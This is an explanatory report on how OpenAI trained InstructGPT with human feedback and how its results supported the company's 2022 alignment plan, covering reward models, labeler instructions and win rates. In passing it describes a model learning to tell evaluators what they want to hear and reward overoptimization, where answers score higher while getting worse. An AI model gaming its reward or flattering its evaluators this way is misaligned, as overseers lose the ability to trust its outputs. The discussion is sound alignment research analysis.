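# InstructGPT as evidence for OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan

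## What did OpenAI's 2022 plan claim, and which InstructGPT results did it cite?

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI announced in January 2022. OpenAI made them by further training GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on the judgments of paid contractors. In August 2022 the company published a plan for making far more capable AI systems do what people intend, with InstructGPT as its main experimental evidence.

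### Background

GPT-3 is a *base model*, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, mostly from the internet. A base model continues a document, whether or not the continuation helps anyone. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, illustrated this with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. He told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that GPT-3 might respond with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. The model is guessing what would come next on a random web page. InstructGPT's reply to the moon-landing request, printed in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), starts "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

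Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller, chosen set of data. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses example answers written by people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns from the rankings to score answers by how much people will probably like them. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with SFT first, then RLHF, and called the contractors who wrote and ranked the answers *labelers*.

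OpenAI used a fairly narrow meaning of "alignment". In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) aimed for models that act in accordance with the user's intentions. These include explicit intentions, like the instruction itself, and implicit ones, like the wish not to receive false or toxic text. In his essay *What is the alignment problem?*, Leike distinguished capability, which is whether a system can do the intended task, from alignment, which is whether it does the task as well as it can. A weak model can therefore be better aligned than a strong one. To attribute a failure to misalignment, an observer would first have to show that the system was able to do the task.

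By that definition, InstructGPT looks like an alignment result. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the January announcement, described the training as a way to unlock abilities GPT-3 already had but users found hard to bring out with prompts.

The last term is the *alignment tax*. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra money, developer time or computing power needed to ensure that a system is aligned, plus any loss in performance, relative to building an unaligned alternative. If fine-tuning makes a model better at following instructions but worse at translating French, the worse translation is part of the tax.

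### The plan of 24 August 2022

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) is a short post by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu about aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a single system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. They wrote that nobody knew of a solution that would keep working as AI improved without limit, and that finding one was probably very difficult. They set the more modest goal of building an AI system aligned and capable enough to do alignment research faster and better than people can, then giving it more and more of the remaining work. They thought this was probably possible without fundamentally new ideas about alignment. They planned to try existing techniques on the most capable models available and record where the techniques succeeded and where they failed.

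The plan has three pillars:

1. human feedback as the training signal for AI models;
2. AI-assisted evaluation, in which models help people judge the outputs of other models;
3. automated alignment research, in which models take over the work of the researchers.

In 2022, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was already OpenAI's main technique for aligning the language models it sold, and OpenAI had used it to train InstructGPT.

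AI-assisted evaluation is meant to address a weakness in RLHF, which works only as far as people can judge the answers. Most people can tell whether a short story follows its instructions, but hardly anyone can find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. Leike, Schulman and Wu warned that a model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. They proposed training other models to help the evaluators, mainly through recursive reward modeling, and had early results from three models. One wrote chapter summaries so that a person could judge the summary of a book without reading the book. Another browsed the web and supplied quotations and links for checking facts. A third wrote critical comments on its own outputs, and people who saw the comments on a summarization task found 50% more flaws on average. The comments still helped when people had deliberately written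 the flawed summaries to look plausible.

Automated alignment research also rests on the claim that judging alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance. If so, human researchers could spend their time reviewing what AI systems produce, and eventually hand over almost all of the intellectual labor. Leike, Schulman and Wu added that such systems would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, which should make them easier to align than a general system or one much smarter than people. They considered language models well suited to the work because these models absorb much about human values from the internet and, as they come out of training, do not pursue goals of their own in the world. They acknowledged that no model was yet capable enough in 2022.

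The later pillars depend on the first. An assistant that points out flaws improves a person's judgment, but RLHF is still needed to train the model on that judgment. OpenAI also named future versions of InstructGPT among the possible foundations for research assistants. In the plan, OpenAI therefore described RLHF as "a core building block" of the proposals it found most promising, and as worth perfecting even if it would not be enough alone. Ouyang and colleagues had made the same point in March using the example of book summarization, a task that people find hard to evaluate directly and for which RLHF was the central method.

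### What the plan cited from InstructGPT

The InstructGPT evidence fills only a few sentences of OpenAI's August post. It comes to four items:

- People preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger.
- Fine-tuning InstructGPT cost less than 2% of the computing power that went into pretraining GPT-3.
- The fine-tuning also took about 20,000 hours of human feedback.
- On average, OpenAI's customers already preferred InstructGPT to the company's pretrained models.

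The first three share a sentence and read as if they describe one model, which is slightly misleading. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, the InstructGPT model that outperformed a model 100 times its size, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The compute figure is for the largest InstructGPT, which also had 175 billion parameters. The mix-up does not make OpenAI's results look better, because the small model took far less computing power to fine-tune than the large one.

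The "people" in the first item were labelers, while the fourth item concerns paying users, and the two groups judged slightly different versions of the models. OpenAI noted in January that the models on its API, the interface through which customers use them, were updated versions trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method. The customers' preference is therefore separate evidence from the paper's comparisons, and in one way stronger, because customers were choosing a tool for their own work.

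It is also vaguer, since Leike, Schulman and Wu attached no number to it. In January, Leike had said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* that customers with access already preferred InstructGPT, and about half of the API's traffic was going through it before OpenAI made it the default. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), posted in early March, said that developers "overwhelmingly" preferred it. By August the wording was "on average", and OpenAI also reported that some customers found InstructGPT's responses significantly less creative than those of the pretrained models. OpenAI had not noticed this when it ran the models on public benchmarks.

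The August post's only figures in support of human feedback are on preference and cost. It gives none on truthfulness, toxicity or bias, and no benchmark scores, although the paper reported all of these. Leike, Schulman and Wu concluded that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in fine-tuning for alignment. They hoped the result would lead other companies to invest more in aligning language models, and users to expect more safety from the models they use.

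### Where the argument about adoption comes from

The August plan does not argue that RLHF will spread because its alignment tax is low, nor does it use the phrase "alignment tax", though readers who know the plan through later discussion may expect it to. The argument comes from related documents, most of them earlier.

In OpenAI's announcement of 27 January, Ryan Lowe and Leike reported that training only on customers' tasks had made the models worse at some academic language tasks. They called this undesirable because developers are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes models worse at things people care about. They had reduced the decline by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the fine-tuning, which produced the variant known as PPO-ptx.

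The full argument is in section 5.1 of the paper, which discusses what InstructGPT implies for alignment research. Ouyang and colleagues reasoned that a technique with a high alignment tax might go unused, which would give developers an incentive to leave highly capable future systems unaligned, so the field needs techniques with a low tax. Their own fine-tuning had reduced performance on some tasks, but they were able to mitigate most of the losses and judged the results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". Because fine-tuning cost so little compared with pretraining, they also suggested that investing more in aligning existing models was a better use of resources than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution".

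Leike later put more weight on competition in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which was circulating by early January 2023. He argued that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them. He also argued that even a company without rivals has reasons to avoid one, because customers pay less for a weaker model and every day of delay costs revenue.

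Customer demand is a different reason to expect adoption, because it gives companies a positive motive, while a low alignment tax only removes an obstacle. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, appealed to demand when he told VentureBeat that the safer and more aligned models were doing much better "from a simple market perspective". His colleagues were more careful in a March post. They wrote that InstructGPT had begun as work on long-term alignment problems, without a commercial motive, and presented its popularity as a welcome case of safety and usefulness going together. They warned that this will not always happen, since more powerful systems will often take longer to evaluate and align, and the delay will reduce profits. Relying on demand also has a drawback, because if companies adopt RLHF to sell products, they will tune it toward what sells, which may not be what the plan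 needs.

### The limits OpenAI stated

Leike, Schulman and Wu called InstructGPT "quite far from fully aligned" because it sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, was not always truthful, did not reliably refuse harmful tasks, and sometimes gave biased or toxic responses. They also did not expect RLHF to be sufficient for aligning AGI. They wrote that aligning the models on the API was much easier because people could supervise most of the tasks without much trouble and the models were not smarter than their supervisors.

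OpenAI expected aligning AGI to involve very different problems from aligning the models of 2022, but it also expected the change from one to the other to be "somewhat continuous". If there were major discontinuities or a paradigm shift instead, most of what it had learned from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful. Leike, Schulman and Wu also allowed that the hardest parts of the problem might be unrelated to the training signal, although a good signal would still be necessary.

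The remaining limitations concern the later pillars. An AI assistant used to evaluate other systems could amplify its own subtle biases or vulnerabilities. The least capable model that can really help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it is properly aligned, in which case the strategy of getting help from AI would not start. OpenAI also said it was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

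In *Alignment is not solved*, which he wrote at Anthropic in January 2026, Leike reported large improvements in the alignment of current models and thought an automated alignment researcher was in sight. But he kept to the main caveat, writing that aligning models whose actions people can no longer understand was still an unsolved problem.

### From InstructGPT to the rest of the plan

OpenAI never set out the case as a single argument. Put together from the plan, the paper and the posts around them, it runs roughly like this:

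1. Training on human feedback works, in that it makes a model follow people's intentions better.
2. It is cheap in computing power, human time and lost capability.
3. Because it works and is cheap, developers will adopt it.
4. It is therefore a sound base for AI-assisted evaluation and for automated alignment research.

The claim that the method works rests on labelers' comparisons and on the assumption that the answers people prefer are the ones that serve the user's intent. The claim that it takes little compute and does little harm to performance is the easiest to check, because OpenAI published compute figures and ran the models on standard tests. The claim that companies would adopt the method was a forecast, and in early 2022 the main example was OpenAI's own API.

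The InstructGPT figures provide the least evidence for the rest of the plan. Labelers mostly ranked answers that they could judge by reading them, whereas the plan needs human feedback to keep working, with help, on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Low cost and popular products do not show that this hardest part of the plan will work. Still, a bad result would have counted heavily against the plan. Leike argued in *What is the alignment problem?* that if researchers could not get even current models to be very aligned, their methods would have to be "pretty fundamentally flawed". When he defended the plan in December 2022, in an essay preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, he counted the evidence so far among his reasons for optimism and repeated that aligning systems smarter than people would look very different.

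## How was InstructGPT trained, and what were its labelers asked to reward?

The training method behind InstructGPT started with simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach behavior that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as a score. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which looked better. A reward model learned to predict the choices and then scored the robot's behavior in people's place. One robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. The reward model made this practical, because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of trial and error, but people had to judge less than 1% of it.

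OpenAI then moved the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Their summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps partly because some labelers looked for copied text as a quick check of accuracy. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained and supervised their labelers much more closely and released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training.

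InstructGPT uses almost the same design, but applies it to whatever tasks OpenAI's customers asked for instead of only summarization. The summarization work had already found a similar result to InstructGPT's best-known one, in which a small model trained with RLHF beat a much larger model trained without it.

### The prompts

Each of the three training steps had its own set of prompts:

| Step | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
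|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Example answers |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers can try OpenAI's models. These customers were using an early version of InstructGPT trained only on example answers, and OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user and excluded customers in its test set from the training data.

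Labelers had to write most of the prompts for the first step themselves, because people seldom gave the ordinary GPT-3 models plain instructions. Some were tasks the labelers made up, others followed uses that customers had described when they applied for access, and a third kind consisted of an instruction with several worked examples. OpenAI made multiple training items from one such instruction by choosing different sets of examples, so the figure of 12,725 items somewhat overstates the variety.

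### Supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the labelers' example answers, most of which were short. Half of the answers to prompts written by labelers were no longer than 18 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

OpenAI trained its SFT models for 16 passes over this data. After the first pass the models were already overfitting, meaning they got worse at predicting example answers outside the training set. But with further passes, people's ratings of the models' writing kept improving, and so did the reward model's scores. Ouyang and colleagues used those scores to choose the final SFT models, so the reward model had some influence even on the models trained without reinforcement learning.

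### The reward model

In the second step, labelers saw between 4 and 9 answers to the same prompt, most of them generated by SFT models. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked the whole set. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one labeler rank each set.

Ranking several answers at once saves time, because the labeler reads the prompt only once and each ranking contains many pairwise comparisons. A set of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for 4 answers and 36 for 9. The 33,207 prompts therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which OpenAI discarded.

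The reward model is a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and a modified last layer, which outputs a single number instead of predicting the next token. OpenAI used the same reward model to train InstructGPT models of every size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted labelers' choices better, but its training was less stable and reinforcement learning with it would have required much more compute.

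OpenAI trained the reward model to minimize this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -E_x\Big[\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{w,\,l}\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler ranked higher, and y_l is the lower-ranked one. The sum runs over every pair of ranked answers to one prompt, and E is the average over all the prompts. The reward model, with parameters θ, gives answer y to prompt x the score r_θ(x, y). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the gap between two scores into a probability.

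Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. The gap is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a labeler will prefer A about 73% of the time. If the labeler preferred A, the loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training pushes the scores further apart. If the labeler preferred B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the scores together nearly three times as hard. If the two scores were equal, the model would predict 50% and the loss would be 0.69 whichever answer the labeler preferred.

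Christiano and colleagues compared this model of preferences to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. A gap of 1.0 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. OpenAI therefore had to set the zero point separately, and shifted the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. A positive score means that an answer scored higher than the labelers' answers did on average.

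The fraction in the formula divides by the number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine ranked answers doesn't count six times as much as a prompt with four. OpenAI also had to process all the pairs from one prompt together. When it shuffled them into the data as separate items, the same answer came up as many as eight times, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

The resulting reward model is noisy. In OpenAI's tests, reward models of this kind matched the labeler's preference about 72% of the time, roughly as often as two labelers agreed with each other.

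### Reinforcement learning

In the third step, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the language model on the reward model's scores, with no labelers involved. PPO makes answers more likely if they scored better than expected and less likely if they scored worse, and it limits how much each update can change the model.

Each training episode consisted of one prompt and one response. The reward model scored the complete response and the episode ended, so the user never replied and nothing the model wrote had later consequences. A prompt could contain the transcript of a chat, but the model still wrote only the next turn. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", after slot machines, where each pull pays out at once and has no effect on the next. OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes, and each prompt came up about eight times.

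The model is trained to maximize more than the reward model's score. The full objective is:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

In this formula, π^RL is the model being trained, φ stands for its parameters, and π^SFT is the supervised model it started from. The expression π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x.

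The term with β penalizes the new model for differing from the supervised model. It is usually called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty grows as the new model makes its answers more likely than the supervised model would have. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If each token in a 100-token answer has become about 1.65 times as likely as it was under the supervised model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 0.5 per token, or 50 for the whole answer. The penalty is then 0.02 × 50 = 1.0, which would cancel answer A's one-point lead over answer B.

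Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from giving only one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable for very different answers, so the model being trained may raise its score while its answers get worse. This is called reward overoptimization. People rated InstructGPT's answers poorly when the penalty's strength, β, was 0 and when it was 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

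OpenAI used the γ term to mix in GPT-3's original training text and limit the drop in performance on standard benchmarks. The term rewards the model for still predicting that text well. For each episode of reinforcement learning, the model also trained on eight pieces of the original text. The method is plain PPO when γ is 0 and PPO-ptx, the version OpenAI named InstructGPT, when γ is 27.8.

The supervised model in the formula was the starting point for reinforcement learning. It was trained for only two passes over the example answers, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, whereas the SFT baseline in OpenAI's later comparisons was trained for 16 passes. When InstructGPT beats that baseline, reinforcement learning is probably the main reason, but the comparison does not isolate its effect because the two supervised models were trained differently.

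### What labelers put first

The reward model could learn only from labelers' judgments of which answer was better, and labelers made those judgments by following written instructions from OpenAI. The instructions changed during the project as the researchers gave feedback and worked out what they wanted to measure. The largest change was in the order of priorities. OpenAI asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

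The evaluation instructions define a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question they meant to ask. A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead. A harmless answer does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, institutions or the environment. As an exception to the usual order of priorities, labelers were to favor an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI told them to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

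Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first in evaluation because these are "what we really care about". They did not use that order in training because they would have had to teach the model to refuse some requests, and they had not decided when it should. Toxic text does harm in a chatbot but is useful to someone building a toxicity filter, and labelers could not see how an answer would be used. The researchers expected customers would need a way to adjust what a model refuses. They also worried that a model taught to refuse would turn down innocent requests. They left decisions about refusals to future work.

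The mismatch between the training and evaluation instructions makes the preference results slightly more convincing. Ziegler and colleagues had warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose judgments trained it, because the model may have learned the quirks of their labeling. InstructGPT was at least evaluated under different instructions from those used in training. This probably did not make the test much harder, because the two sets of instructions give the same ranking whenever the most helpful answer is also true and harmless. A request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career, for example, creates little conflict between the criteria. Labelers marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content. Conflicts between helpfulness and truth may have been more common, but OpenAI did not report a count.

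InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests, but OpenAI had asked for training data that put the user's request first, so this compliance is weak evidence that RLHF cannot teach a model to refuse. InstructGPT is also weak evidence that RLHF can teach refusal without making a model much less useful. OpenAI reported a low alignment tax, but for a model trained to be helpful first, and a model that also had to decide when to refuse might have lost some of its usefulness.

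OpenAI told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved.

### How training has changed since

By 2026, little of InstructGPT's three-step recipe remained in its original form. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who had worked on post-training (everything developers do to a base model after pretraining) at the nonprofit AI2, reviewed the steps in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Judging from what companies publish, he said, they no longer use many example answers written by people. Some human rankings are probably still involved, but he guessed that synthetic data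 plays a much bigger role. He said reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, has taken over much of that role. In *Lecture 5* of his course, Lambert uses the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20, where the model earns a reward of 1 if it answers 77. A request to explain opportunity cost has no definitive answer, so the response still needs a learned score. The training algorithm can be the same for both. RLVR is less useful for the kind of work OpenAI planned in 2022, because no program can check whether a proposal for aligning AI is sound.

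In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek centered its R1 model on large-scale reinforcement learning of this kind. Over the following year, several developers began training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and then combining them. In one version, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a general model writes its own answers and learns to match, token by token, the predictions of whichever specialist covers the subject.

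NVIDIA's detailed published recipes give some idea of where human feedback fits now. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the primary stage of reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards (RLVR), the next covered software engineering, and RLHF followed to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction. Timbers told Interconnects that this RLHF stage had brought "pretty massive gains", and he suspected that other developers had moved away from RLHF partly because of fashion. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA supplemented consecutive stages of reinforcement learning with distillation from specialist models. In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described two models. Super, the larger one, went through supervised fine-tuning, RLVR and RLHF, and also learned from several specialist models, including one for alignment. Lightning had only supervised fine-tuning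 and RLVR.

RLHF is still used elsewhere too. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that models trained heavily with verifiable rewards still use large amounts of it. In November 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) still listed RLHF among the three main methods of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert described a process of many rounds. In each round, the model generates new answers, and either a reward model or another language model acting as a judge scores them.

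## What did the human comparisons measure, and how large was the win?

OpenAI tested InstructGPT much as it had trained it, by having labelers rank several answers to the same prompt. It reported the results mainly as win rates, meaning the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred one model's answer to another's.

### The test

Ouyang and colleagues assembled a test set of 3,196 Playground prompts from customers whose prompts they had kept out of the training data. The set covered roughly 1,800 customers, with an average of fewer than two prompts each.

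Half of the prompts were 49 tokens or shorter. When labelers sorted a similar set of prompts by purpose, about 57% were requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. Most prompts therefore had no single correct answer to check against.

As in training, labelers scored each answer from 1 to 7 before ranking the set. They also marked specific faults, such as failing to attempt the right task. To avoid comparing every pair of models, Ouyang and colleagues compared each model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they chose because it performed near the middle of the group. If labelers prefer a model to this baseline 50% of the time, the two are about equally good by this measure.

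Labelers could mark two answers as tied, and OpenAI encouraged them to do so when the answers seemed similar in quality. Ouyang and colleagues did not explain how they counted ties in the win rates, and the counting method can change a win rate by several points. A model that wins 80 of 100 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 10 has a win rate of 80% if only outright wins count, 85% if a tie counts as half a win, and 89% if the researchers drop the ties.

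### The results

The largest InstructGPT model clearly won all its direct comparisons. The right-hand column below shows the win rates converted to log-odds, a scale explained later.

| Opponent of 175B InstructGPT (all 175B) | InstructGPT's win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% | 0.90 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | 1.27 |
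| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% | 1.32 |
| SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% | 1.02 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, which account for sampling error in the comparisons. An interval of ±3 points around 85% is about what 500 independent comparisons would give. The intervals don't account for how the choice of labelers or their instructions might have changed the results.

The comparison with plain GPT-3 is a little unfair, because a base model may not treat an instruction as something to carry out. A *few-shot prompt* helps by putting worked examples before the customer's request. To find a good one, two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and entered their two best prompts in a contest. Almeida won with the prompt that earned GPT-3 the highest scores from the reward model. GPT-3 did much better with this prompt but still lost to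 InstructGPT 71% of the time.

OpenAI's best-known result is that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues supported it with a chart of win rates against the SFT model, where the small InstructGPT scored higher than the large GPT-3. They reported that this was true even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. The direction of the result is clear, but they did not report how often the small InstructGPT would beat GPT-3 in a direct comparison.

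FLAN and T0 are public collections of academic language tasks, each with an instruction attached. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Labelers rated the resulting models about as highly as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and below the SFT model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the FLAN and T0 models fell short of InstructGPT because academic collections favor tasks a program can score and lack the variety of customers' requests. The comparison also somewhat favored InstructGPT, since the test prompts came from the same source as most of its training prompts.

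Labelers' marks for specific faults were consistent with the rankings. They found that InstructGPT attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. They also judged its language more suitable for a customer assistant.

### How much each step contributed

Labelers liked GPT-3's answers least. A few-shot prompt improved them, supervised fine-tuning improved them further, and reinforcement learning (PPO) produced the best. Mixing pretraining text into PPO training, as PPO-ptx does, made little difference to labelers' preferences.

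Percentages are awkward for measuring how much of the gap each step closed, because a win rate cannot go above 100%. Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a win rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. Differences between the reward model's scores are on the same scale. For the two comparisons with GPT-3:

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx 1.73 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.71}{0.29}\approx 0.90$$

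The few-shot prompt therefore cuts InstructGPT's lead roughly in half, from 1.73 to 0.90. Allowing for sampling error in both win rates, the true reduction could be anywhere from about a third to three-fifths. A good prompt that took an hour or so to find, with no training, probably gave GPT-3 a large part of InstructGPT's advantage. This fits OpenAI's description of the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

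The estimate uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each language model has a single level of quality and that the log-odds of labelers preferring one to another equal the difference between their levels. OpenAI's other win rates can be used to test this assumption. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model 29.8% of the time, which puts it 0.86 below the SFT model on the log-odds scale. InstructGPT is 1.02 above the SFT model, so it should lead the FLAN model by about 1.87 and win 87% of the time. It actually won 78% of the time. Against the T0 model, which beat the SFT model 26.8% of the time, InstructGPT's predicted win rate is 88% and its actual rate was 79%.

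Adding gaps this way therefore exaggerates the total. If the same is true of GPT-3, the few-shot prompt helped somewhat more than estimated. The test is itself rough. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues kept the 85% and 71% results but left out the three win rates against the SFT model.

The same arithmetic is less useful for estimating how much supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each contributed. InstructGPT's lead of 1.02 over the SFT model is nearly 60% of its lead over GPT-3, which would make reinforcement learning the larger contribution. But 1.02 is also more than InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, which would put prompted GPT-3 ahead of the SFT model, and Ouyang and colleagues found the opposite. The confidence intervals overlap, so the conflict may be due to chance, but the ranking of the models is still more reliable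 than any estimate of the gaps between them.

### Checks on the result

Customers had written the test prompts for use with an early InstructGPT model, so the wording may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had submitted to GPT-3. Many of these were written so that a natural continuation would complete the task. One contained a passage followed by a line introducing a simpler version for a second grader, so the model only had to continue with that version. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. This is probably the most reassuring of the checks, because it removes much of the advantage that the choice of prompts gave InstructGPT.

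OpenAI also hired a separate group of labelers who had produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers, so the model had not simply learned the original labelers' quirks. But both groups came from the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, and differed mainly in that the new labelers had not taken OpenAI's screening test. The result therefore holds for similar contractors, but may not hold for the wider public.

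Ouyang and colleagues did a similar check on the reward model. They divided the training labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four groups' choices and tested it on the fifth's, and repeated this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of choices by labelers in their training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% of choices by labelers in the held-out group. The small drop suggests that most of what the reward models learned was common to these labelers, all of whom had passed the same screening.

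Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed. Labelers who had skipped the screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 ± 1.3%. Ouyang and colleagues called these rates quite high for such a complex task. In OpenAI's earlier summarization work, researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time.

Because only one person labeled most comparisons, the 85% win rate could mean two different things. Almost everyone might prefer InstructGPT's answer on 85% of prompts and GPT-3's on the rest, or 85% of people might prefer InstructGPT's answer on every prompt while the other 15% always prefer GPT-3's. In the second case, two randomly chosen labelers would agree 0.85² + 0.15² of the time, or about 75%, which is close to the agreement OpenAI measured across all kinds of comparisons. Several people would have to label the same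 comparisons to show which reading is closer to the truth. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that more labels per example would help identify where people disagree and where a single model is unlikely to suit them all.

### Whose preferences these were

OpenAI selected about 40 contractors as its training labelers. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers to customers' prompts, and wrote replies to delicate requests. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the replies. It also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech for, because it could not legally hire people by demographic group. The final choice was partly subjective.

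The ranking test favored people who already tended to agree with the researchers. The researchers then wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. So the labelers' preferences were not independent of OpenAI's, and Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the models to their own preferences as well as the labelers'.

Of the nineteen labelers who answered a voluntary survey about themselves, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Almost all the prompts were in English, and OpenAI acknowledged in its January announcement that this biased InstructGPT toward the cultural values of English speakers.

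Customers also influenced the result by deciding what the models had to do. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, so the customers were disproportionately from the company's networks. A customer's aims may also conflict with those of its users. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible.

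The labelers never met these customers, so OpenAI asked them to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to skip it if the task was very unclear. They marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts. For the rest, the win rate measures how well an answer fits a labeler's guess about what the customer wanted, and the guess may be wrong without anyone noticing.

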